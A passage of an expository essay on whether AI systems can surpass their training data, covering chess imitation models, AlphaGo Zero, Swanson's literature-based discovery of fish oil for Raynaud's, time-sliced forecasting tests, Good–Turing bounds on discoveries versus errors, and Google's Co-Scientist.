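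It may also explain why the 1500 model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. As evidence, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. They could measure this only in positions that appeared more than a hundred times in their sample, mostly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that such a small model can't play much above 1500 without seeing the board, since the two successful models reached nearly the same rating although they learned from different players.

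In either case, the experiment shows imitators beating weak players and provides little evidence about imitating the strongest. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

### What simulated experts showed

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by some of the same researchers, describes skill denoising (cancelling unrelated errors), skill selection (following whoever knows the subject) and skill generalisation (combining what different experts know). These closely resemble Cunningham's noise, specialisation and interpolation.

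The researchers tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things linked by 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Because the names were fictional, no model could have learned the facts beforehand. Each simulated expert believed some of the true facts and some false statements, made by swapping a name for another of the same kind, and wrote paragraphs stating those beliefs. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and then had it complete the true facts.

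In the denoising experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% right at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct name and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. The correct answer can therefore be the most common one even when far fewer than half the experts give it, provided their errors don't cluster.

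To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics. An expert who knew a fraction s of a topic wrote down each relevant fact with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts wrote in proportion to their knowledge, and at lower values they wrote less selectively. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, and its accuracy improved as α approached 1.

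Selection can work even at temperature 1. The proof that rules this out assumes that every expert has equal weight on every question, and here the weights differ. For two experts a and b, transcendence at temperature 1 requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the expert's share of what the model reads about it, and E is the average over questions. In words, the expert who writes more about a question must tend to be the one who is better at it.

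This can correct the vote when experts share a mistake. In the three-expert example, the best move becomes the most likely again if each misled expert plays fewer than half as many games as expert 1 from those positions. The published experiment shows selection working when the errors are random. It does not quite show selection correcting a shared mistake, because its method includes no step that makes experts share a false belief.

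Generalisation was much harder. A typical question was which award the screenwriter of a certain work had received, where one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew about the award. The researchers used a larger model, with a billion weights, and gave it 80,000 examples of two-step questions in which a single expert knew both facts. The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required combining facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a crude guessing rule.

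More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write the intermediate answer first raised it to over 60%. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, some expert could have answered the remaining question about the award, so the model only has to select that expert's answer instead of generalising.

The poor result without that step is hard to reconcile with the paper's theory that training favours the simplest rule that fits the data. Memorising 80,000 two-step answers takes 80,000 entries, whereas storing the single facts takes about 54,500, plus a fixed amount for learning to combine them. If that amount is small, the model should have learned to combine facts reliably, but it didn't. More examples helped steadily, but any single expert knows only a limited number of two-step facts, so the supply of such examples runs out.

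### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go programs surpassed the best human players by doing more than imitating human games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and for decades nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead.

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, first learned from human games. Its developers trained a neural network on nearly 30 million positions to predict the move a strong player had made, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then let a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to make the moves from won games more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The developers trained another network on further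 self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search. It explored many possible continuations, concentrating on promising moves, and chose the move it had explored most. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, four games to one.

Human games remained useful even after AlphaGo had trained by playing against itself. The program played better when the network trained to imitate human players suggested moves for its search than when the stronger, self-trained network did. The developers guessed that the self-trained network focused too narrowly on the best replies, while human players had tried a wider range of moves.

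AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. It started with random play and learned by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). In each position, its network estimated the chance of winning and gave every move a probability. A search then looked ahead, using those estimates to guide 1,600 simulations, and produced better move probabilities. The program used these to choose its move, and continued this way to the end of the game. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the actual winner. Later searches used the improved network, so they produced even better probabilities for it to learn from.

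After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis say it was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

DeepMind tested that explanation by training a network of the same design to predict human moves, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was stronger after about a day of self-play. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting experts' moves. So predicting experts' moves and playing well are different skills, and past a certain level, training for one no longer improves the other.

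However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of human data. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero produced about thirty times as many games as the human collection contained, and each move came with search results. More human games, or a search-based analysis of every human position, might have narrowed the gap.

It also doesn't show that starting from human games holds a program back. A later version called AlphaGo Master trained on both human games and self-play, and it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but only after 40 days of training and with a larger network than in the three-day run. By then, both programs were far stronger than any human player.

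### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who worked on both programs, later drew a general lesson from them with Richard Sutton. They divide recent AI history into eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo Zero discovered their own knowledge but were limited to the games they played. In the era of human data, language models became much broader by learning from text but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton want an era of experience that combines this breadth with the ability to discover knowledge.

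In 2025, they thought that developers had already used, or would soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Generating more text by a fixed procedure would not help for long, because the program would outgrow the procedure. Self-play avoids this problem, since the games get harder as the player gets better. They also argued that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside current human understanding, so existing human data can't contain them.

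They conclude that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Such a system would run for months or years instead of answering one question at a time, and it would operate instruments as well as write text. It would also learn a model of the world that predicts the effects of its actions, and could use that model to plan.

The other side argues that an AI can start from human data and go beyond it. *If Anyone Builds It* cites AlphaGo itself, which learned from a large number of human games and still beat the best players. On this view, the limits are the network's design and the computation available to it. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did many of the same things its programmers did when they played, such as considering possible continuations, but faster and with fewer errors. A system that learns general habits of reasoning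 from people could likewise apply them better than people do.

AlphaGo supports only part of this reply. It started with human games and went on to beat the best human players, so learning from human data does not always limit a system permanently. But AlphaGo also had self-play, search and an exact way to tell who had won, so its success is not evidence that imitation alone would have been enough. The chess models, which relied on imitation alone, surpassed only weak players.

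Much of the disagreement is over what it means for data to contain a discovery. Axioms and measurements such as Brahe's can imply results that nobody has noticed, and a system could find these by thinking longer about the existing record. But if two theories fit every existing measurement and differ only about an experiment that nobody has run, more thought about the record can't settle which is right. Silver and Sutton's argument holds in that case, but they apply it to both mathematics and science.

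### What a game supplies that most sciences lack

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because the rules of Go supplied nearly everything it needed to learn. The rules determine exactly what happens after every move, so a computer can play the real game rather than an approximation. They also determine who has won without an expert's judgment.

Games are also quick to play. Each move in AlphaGo Zero's training took about 0.4 seconds, and many games ran at once. A laboratory running one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to complete 4.9 million of them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug designed with AI still needs real-world trials, which take time, and suggest that such delays might naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

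Self-play also gives a program an opponent that matches its own strength as it improves. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better. Scientific problems don't get easier to suit a beginner, so a chemist looking for a catalyst may have a thousand failures without any sign of which were closest to success.

Formal mathematics shares most of these advantages, because a proof checker can score attempts exactly and with little computation. In other fields, researchers can try to build a simulator, and Silver and Sutton suggest using one as a source of reward for designing materials. But such a simulator is only as accurate as the physics and approximations that people put into it. A system trained in it may find designs that no person would have thought of, but it may also find designs that score well only because of the simulator's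 errors and fail in the laboratory. Go doesn't carry this risk, because a program can simulate the game's rules exactly.

Science also lacks a single definition of winning. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose that a user state a goal, and that a network turn it into a combination of measurable signals and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This brings back human judgement, but users judge results after seeing their effects. Someone who tastes a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. Judging a scientific result this way might mean waiting years to see whether other researchers could build on it.

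## Finding unnoticed links in published research

Some researchers have looked for discoveries in the existing scientific literature, without new experiments or self-play. Scientists mostly read within their own specialties, so one field may publish half of an argument and another field the other half without anyone reading both. A program that joined the halves could produce a conclusion that no expert had published. This approach, called literature-based discovery, applies Cunningham's interpolation to millions of real papers.

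### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The field began in 1986 with Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago's library school. He was interested in Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off the blood supply. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes his search. He looked for articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick, or viscous, and that their red blood cells were less flexible than normal. He then looked for articles on these properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

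Another link involved platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson noted that Raynaud's patients tended to have platelets that clumped together too readily, and that an ingredient of fish oil reduced clumping. Fish oil's effects on the blood therefore suggested that it might help these patients.

Nobody had published the idea that fish oil might ease Raynaud's. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil's effects on blood with 34 on how similar changes might ease Raynaud's, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues connecting the two groups. A doctor may still have had the idea without publishing it. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, accept this and limit their claim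 to the public record, since nobody can check what scientists have privately thought.

### Open and closed searches

Swanson's reasoning is known as the ABC model. A is a possible cause or treatment (fish oil), C is a disease (Raynaud's), and B is anything that connects them (blood viscosity). If some papers link A to B, others link B to C, and none links A to C, then the connection between A and C may be worth investigating. In a closed search, the researcher suspects a link between a particular A and C and looks for Bs that connect them. In an open search, the researcher starts with only one of the two, such as a disease, and looks for both the Bs and a promising A.

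The chain does not prove anything about A and C, as Swanson and Smalheiser stress. A treatment can improve blood viscosity without helping a patient whose trouble has another cause. A shared term also doesn't show the direction of an effect. If fish oil had thickened the blood, "blood viscosity" would still have appeared in both sets of papers, but the sensible conclusion would have been that fish oil might do harm. In one of Swanson and Smalheiser's later cases, the indirect links suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug that seemed to protect against Alzheimer's disease, might make patients' thinking worse.

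In *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025), Cestnik, Kastrin and colleagues reran both kinds of search with modern software. For the closed search, they collected the titles that Swanson could have found by the end of November 1985, 1,273 on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil, and removed any that appeared in both sets. The Raynaud's titles contained 4,554 different words and two-word phrases, and the fish oil titles contained 1,059. Only 27 terms appeared in both lists, including "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", the three links the researchers were looking for. A person could read the other 24 in a minute, but would need some medical knowledge to see which of the 27 matter.

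For the open search, they started from migraine and tried to recover its connection to magnesium, another of Swanson's findings. They took 1,156 articles on migraine, which librarians had indexed under 1,812 standard subject headings. They kept only headings for proteins, bodily processes and the like, which left 116. They chose three to follow up from the top of a ranked list: the narrowing of blood vessels, platelet clumping, and spreading cortical depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain. They searched for each one, applied the same kind of filter, and got 11, 73 and 13 headings. Ten headings turned up in all three searches, and calcium and magnesium ranked highest. Four papers already connected calcium with migraine, but none connected magnesium with it, so magnesium was the new hypothesis.

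Nobody typed "magnesium" into the open search, which makes it look more impressive, but a person who knew what Swanson had found chose the filters and the three intermediate topics. With other reasonable choices, magnesium might have ended up far down the list.

### The clinical trial

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested fish oil on 32 people with Raynaud's. They gave each patient 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. They cooled the patients' fingers and timed how long the blood flow took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

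The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. Five of 11 such patients on fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold test at one of the later visits, compared with one of nine on olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues give a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but the groups were small. If the oil had made no difference, at least five of the six patients who stopped having attacks would still have been in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time by chance.

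Swanson presented the result as support for his method in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). It does support the method, but a single small trial can't establish that a treatment works, and few people followed it up. Fifteen years later, Wren searched for papers on both subjects in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the trial itself, and the last found no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with a particular blood disorder.

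The proposed link between magnesium and migraine received more support. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in people with migraine or an improvement when they took supplements, though that count includes only favourable reports. The pair had published seven such links by then, and they say medical researchers later corroborated several of them.

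These cases show that published research can contain useful conclusions that no expert has drawn, but they are weaker evidence that a machine can draw them. Swanson found the fish oil connection mostly by reading titles. Arrowsmith, the program he later built with Smalheiser, listed the words that two sets of titles had in common, and the user had to do the rest. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that recognising a meaningful connection took "a high level of subject expertise".

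### Why medicine changed so little

One librarian found a treatment by reading titles. A computer search of all the medical literature found thousands of candidate treatments, but the problem with this approach turned out to be that it produced so many.

Wren built a network of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other items from 12.9 million medical abstracts and other records. Linking any two items that appeared in the same record produced about 10.9 million links. The average item had about 193 direct links, so two steps from a typical item would reach roughly 37,000 others (193 × 193) if none of the neighbours overlapped. In practice, a few very common terms, such as "blood", which appeared in 17.5% of the records, connect almost any starting point to most of the network. Finding an indirect link is therefore easy and not very informative, because nearly everything in medicine has one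 to nearly everything else.

The candidates therefore need ranking. The obvious method is to count how many Bs an A and a C share, but this favours vague terms, and "blood", "males" and "females" came out near the top of Wren's lists. Wren tried a score that gives less weight to common terms. For two items that appear in the same records, it is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

where P is the share of records that mention an item or pair. If A and B each appear in 10% of records and have nothing to do with each other, they should appear together in 1%, giving a score of 1. If they appear together in 4%, the score is 4. For an indirect connection, Wren took the weaker of the two links in each A–B–C chain and averaged over all the Bs.

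The new score was much better than counting at recovering well-known associations, but it ranked Swanson's discoveries lower. Fish oil fell from 1,025th to 1,512th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium fell from 166th to 458th on the list for migraine. Even using the ranking by counting, a clinic that tested one candidate a month from the top of the list would have taken about 85 years to reach fish oil.

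Many systems recognise only concepts in a standard list such as the Unified Medical Language System, partly so that they can treat synonyms as one concept. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) point out in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* that this confines the search to subjects the list already covers well. A new idea often involves something that nobody has yet named or catalogued. A link between two entries also leaves out what a doctor would want to know, such as the dose and which patients might benefit. Experts have to supply these details and check the results at several stages, which makes the process slow.

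Researchers also had little evidence about which systems worked, because they kept testing them on the same few successes. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (2006) observes that evaluating a system almost always meant replicating Swanson's earliest findings. A designer who knows the answer is fish oil can adjust filters and rankings until the system returns it. Such a test also treats fish oil as the best idea available in 1985, so a system gets no credit for ranking a better one higher.

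### Testing a system on later discoveries

Time-sliced evaluation is a fairer test than checking a system against one famous case. Researchers choose a date, give the system only work published before it, and compare the system's suggestions with papers published afterwards. The designers may still know what happened later, but it is much harder to tune a system to match thousands of later findings than to match one.

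An early success came from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network, with no chemical rules built in, on 3.3 million abstracts to predict which words appear near each other. The network gives every word a vector, a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The researchers ranked materials by how close their vectors were to that of "thermoelectric", the word for materials that turn heat into electricity. Some of the closest had never appeared in an abstract with that word. Their vectors were close because they appeared near other words that also appear near known thermoelectrics, so the method is a kind of ABC search that uses thousands of Bs at once.

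To test it, the researchers repeated the training using only abstracts published up to various past years. The top 50 materials were on average about eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. One good thermoelectric, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, was first reported in 2012 but would have ranked in the top five in 2008.

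The eightfold figure is based on materials that people went on to study, whether or not they worked well. Chemists choose what to study partly by analogy with materials that already work, and word vectors measure much the same similarity. So the program may have predicted what chemists would study as much as what would work well. Even so, it identified some good materials years before people studied them.

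Large language models make time-slicing harder, because their training data may already include the later papers. *HindSight* (2026) asks for research ideas as of June 2023 from a model whose knowledge runs to December 2023. It treats the six-month gap as a safety margin, but the gap means the model could have been trained on papers from the first six months of the 30-month period it had to anticipate. *InquiTree* (2026), which tested language models on research questions taken from papers, suggests that this overlap matters. All but one of the models did worse on papers published after their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data end. Newer papers may also be harder, but the models probably did better on older papers partly because they had memorized some of the content.

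Scoring is also difficult. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) notes that a broad prediction can match many later papers while committing its author to very little. "Gut bacteria affect mood" would match dozens. A test can also give away most of the answer. In *BIODISCO*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) gave a team of language-model agents 300 pairs of genes, chemicals and diseases from later papers. The agents generated a hypothesis about each pair, and a classifier labeled it as a positive or negative relationship. They were right 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of pair, compared with about half for guessing. But the researchers had already picked the pairs, whereas Swanson had to pick fish oil and Raynaud's out of everything in medicine.

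Many recent systems have not been tested even in these ways. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) finds that language-model discovery systems have mostly been evaluated by present-day judges, such as simulated reviewers or the system itself, rather than against later papers. Some teams have gone further and tested their systems' hypotheses in the laboratory.

### Forecasting biomedical findings

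Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger time-sliced tests in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, and their system had to choose its own pairs. They collected the conclusions of about three million biomedical abstracts from before the end of March 2023, turned each conclusion into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and sorted the conclusions into 407 subject areas. Within each area, they trained a simple classifier to tell the oldest quarter of the conclusions from the newest quarter, and it was right about 85% of the time on average. Each classifier gave a direction in which its subject had been moving. They then moved the vectors of existing conclusions, mostly recent ones in the main test, a little further in that direction and had a language model turn the new vectors back into sentences.

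They then extracted every pair of biomedical items, such as a drug and a disease, that appeared together in a generated sentence. At the best settings, about 2% of the pairs were absent from the earlier literature but appeared in a set of 236,057 conclusions published after the cutoff. By comparison, guessing among new pairs succeeded 0.00095% of the time when items were picked completely at random, and 0.689% of the time when they were picked in proportion to how many connections they already had.

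The second comparison is the informative one, because anyone can guess that people will publish more about cancer. The system did about three times better than the guesses in that comparison. If anything, this understates its advantage, because the guesses included only new pairs, while the system's output also included old ones. The system also did better than the same small language model given ordinary prompts or a literature search, but Chang and colleagues did not compare it with others' elaborate multi-agent systems.

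Some of the remaining 98% of pairs were already known, and others may be true but unstudied, because a few years is a short time to fund, run and publish biomedical research. The successful 2% were not all correct, since two items in the same sentence may have no real connection, and researchers may study a pair because it is fashionable.

Chang and colleagues therefore also looked at whole hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, in which doctors engineer a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. The system generated 1,465 of them. GPT-5 rated 240 as highly novel, and two immunologists judged 37 of those to be both novel and plausible. One proposed using a receptor called NKG2D to target synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer of soft tissue. Before the cutoff, researchers had used NKG2D-based cells against bone and liver cancers, and CAR-T cells with other targets against synovial sarcoma, but had not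 published any work using NKG2D against synovial sarcoma. In June 2026 another group reported that this approach controlled tumours in mice.

That prediction has the same form as Swanson's. An expert in CAR-T therapy might well have made it too, but nobody asked experts to make predictions from the same literature. The immunologists who explained the significance of selected examples could see the later papers, so these cases provide little evidence of how often the system's ideas would succeed.

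### How many errors a discovery costs

A system that goes beyond what it has read will sometimes be wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how many errors such a system must make for each discovery, and how many discoveries it can make.

They start from an old problem in statistics. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 30 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 30 in 100. If most species had turned up many times, the birdwatcher would have seen nearly everything there was to see. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it works for statements as well as birds. If a training set has N documents with one statement each, the once-seen rate is

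μ = (number of statements that appear exactly once) / N.

It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next true statement drawn from the same source is one the model has never seen. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the statements seen once monofacts.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this idea in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. A calibrated model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur, so the total probability it gives to unseen statements must be about as large as the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true to anyone who has seen only the training data. Under those assumptions, almost everything new that the model produces is false, and discovery is practically impossible for any learning method.

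That is reasonable for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, but science has patterns. A chemist who has never seen a particular compound can tell that it is more plausible than a random string of elements. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide statements into three groups: those the model has seen, a frontier of possible truths, and everything else. The training data make a frontier statement plausible but don't settle it, so its probability of being true given those data lies between α and β, two numbers between 0 and 1. Statements in the third group look no more plausible than random falsehoods, as in the older theory.

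If γ is the average probability of being true among the frontier statements that the model actually produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors on the frontier is

γ / (1 − γ).

If a tenth of frontier statements are true and the model can't tell which, γ is 0.1 and the ratio of discoveries to errors is 0.1/0.9, or nine errors for every discovery. At γ = 0.5, it makes one error per discovery. A model that favours more plausible candidates can raise γ, but no higher than β, because the training data contain nothing that would let it do better.

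The theory also limits the total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected share of the model's output that consists of discoveries is at most

β × (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N)),

where c is the calibration error, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. The last term allows for an unrepresentative training sample and shrinks as N grows. Suppose β is 0.2, the once-seen rate is 0.3, and the calibration and sampling errors are small enough to ignore. The model then spends at most 30% of its output on the frontier, and at most a fifth of that is true, so at most 6% of its output can be discoveries. The sampling error is not always small. With 10,000 documents and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.035, which raises the limit to 6.7%.

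There is a lower bound too:

α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N)).

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost nothing is true, and m measures how heavily false statements outnumber true ones there. If α is 0.05, half of the unseen statements fall outside the frontier, and the other errors are again negligible, then at least 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75% of the model's output will be discoveries. This lower limit is an eighth of the upper limit, so the theory gives a wide range even when every quantity is known.

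Both bounds rise with μ. Rare facts make a model more likely to make up facts, and on this account they also give it more room for discovery.

### Training on facts seen once

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by varying the once-seen rate while keeping the amount of training the same. In the materials experiment, they trained two openly available language models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on entries from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. They then tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, which was released after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

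For each test material, the model received the chemical elements, some target properties, and the positions of the atoms without their identities, and had to give the exact formula. The researchers counted a training example as once-seen if no other example contained the same set of elements, and they varied the share of such examples from 0% to 100%. Training had two stages, one with 10,000 examples and the other with 4,000 that included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

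These are the results for gpt-oss-20b after both stages, when a single correct formula in 16 attempts counted as success:

| Once-seen share of training examples | Success with atom positions | Success without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain was 6.5 percentage points with the atom positions and 6.7 without them, and most of it came in the upper half of the range. More reasoning at test time raised the success rate, but the once-seen share still affected it.

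In the DNA experiment, the models had to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce specified changes in gene activity in three human cell types. An example counted as once-seen if no other training example overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. The first training stage used 20,000 examples and the second used 4,000. The test examples were randomly selected from a dataset released in October 2024, also after the models' cutoffs. Both models' success rates again rose steadily as the share of once-seen examples increased, after both training stages and with either one attempt or 16.

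A training set with many once-seen examples usually also covers more kinds of material, so variety might explain the gain. To test this, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements. At a once-seen share of 0%, every combination appeared twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Success still rose with the once-seen share, except when the researchers repeated the second stage of training three or five times. This exception fits the theory, because repetition made the models' calibration worse, especially where the once-seen share was high.

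The materials task is easier than the word "discovery" suggests, because the model is told which elements to use and how many atoms to place, and only has to work out the proportions. But the scoring is strict, since a different formula that met all the requirements would count as a failure. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not give the task to chemists, so the results can't be used to compare the models with experts.

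### What the bounds assume

The bounds apply when the model's questions come from the same source as its training data. When the researchers held back materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and errors both rose with the once-seen share, as the theory predicts. In the 2025 materials, the mix of elements had shifted about 13 times as far from the training data, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction need not hold there. This seriously restricts a theory of discovery, because new science often differs from old science in this way.

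On the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was unseen whatever the once-seen share, so the unseen share had almost no room to grow, and discoveries increased by replacing errors. The researchers also estimated that ρ, the share of unseen output that misses the frontier, stayed about the same. If the unseen share and ρ are both constant, the model must have become better at choosing among plausible candidates, which means γ rose. The bounds allow this but do not predict it from the once-seen rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the practical recommendation to train on many rare examples than for the explanation behind it.

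The proofs depend on several other assumptions. One is that every statement on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β, and nobody knows how to measure either number for a real science. The 6% limit comes directly from choosing β = 0.2. Another is that the model does not lump frontier statements together with ones it has already seen. The proofs also assume that the training data contain no false statements. The scientific literature plainly does contain them, and a mistaken finding that many papers repeat would count as known.

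The theory fits mathematics poorly. Uzunoglu and colleagues count a statement as known if the training data determine whether it is true, however long that might take to work out. Every theorem that follows from axioms in the training data therefore counts as known. The theory is about guesses that the evidence leaves open, so it does not limit what a model can prove.

The ratio of errors to discoveries also describes a model's output before anyone has checked it. At nine errors per discovery, a laboratory that needs a month to test each candidate will take ten months on average to find a discovery. If a computer can check each candidate in a second, the average wait is ten seconds, so the ratio hardly matters.

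## Laboratory tests of hypotheses from language models

A language model can write hundreds of hypotheses in a day, but a laboratory may need weeks to test one. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn that so many hypotheses could hinder science unless researchers find reliable ways to check them. A useful system therefore has to pick out the few ideas most worth testing. Google and Anthropic have each built such a system, and scientists have tested proposals from both in the laboratory.

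### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist system. A scientist states a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language. Several agents, which are copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions, then work on the goal.

- The generation agent searches for papers and proposes hypotheses, partly by staging debates between simulated scientists.
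- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and checks whether anyone has already published it.
- The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, again through simulated debate, and picks a winner.
- The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates.
- The evolution agent rewrites the highest-ranked hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or borrowing an analogy.
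- The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and passes them to the other agents.

A supervisor agent assigns the tasks, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights never change, so any improvement comes from the notes the agents pass to one another.

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. In the standard formula, a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B with probability

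1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 1200 should beat one rated 1400 about 24% of the time. If it wins, its rating rises by a constant, commonly 32, multiplied by 1 − 0.24. With a constant of 32, it gains about 24 points and the other hypothesis loses the same number.

Gemini picks the winner of each debate between hypotheses in Co-Scientist, whereas the rules determine the winner in chess. A high rating therefore means only that Gemini tends to prefer a hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. But the system used notes on what had won earlier debates to produce the later hypotheses, so they might have become more likely to win without becoming more accurate.

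For 15 of the goals, biomedical researchers supplied their own best guesses, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than theirs. The model did the judging, so this is not direct evidence that it beat the experts. In a separate test, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 goals the experts had set. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, so the experts barely preferred it. They did not rank the human guesses.

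### A match with an unpublished finding

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can include genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails, so it needs a phage's tail to get into another bacterium.

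José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs came to exist in so many species. Their experiments showed that cf-PICI heads can join with tails from different phages, which lets them enter whichever species each tail fits. Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist the same question and gave it a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails to widen their range of hosts.

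The model could not have memorised an unpublished answer, which avoids the main weakness of tests based on later papers. But much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the same group had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, and New Scientist reported in 2025 that they had given this paper to Co-Scientist. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

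That is a fair description of Swanson's method, and the experts took some time to do the same. According to New Scientist, they had assumed that a cf-PICI could only take tails from phages in the same cell, and later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. A system that missed this assumption would have found the answer more easily than the people who held it. One question is not enough to show whether Co-Scientist analyzed the problem better or benefited by chance from missing something that usually matters.

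The two days also aren't comparable with the years the group spent on the problem, because the group had to prove its answer. And the group chose a question it knew had an answer.

### A drug candidate for leukaemia

Google's researchers also used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. All three already had some evidence in their favour.

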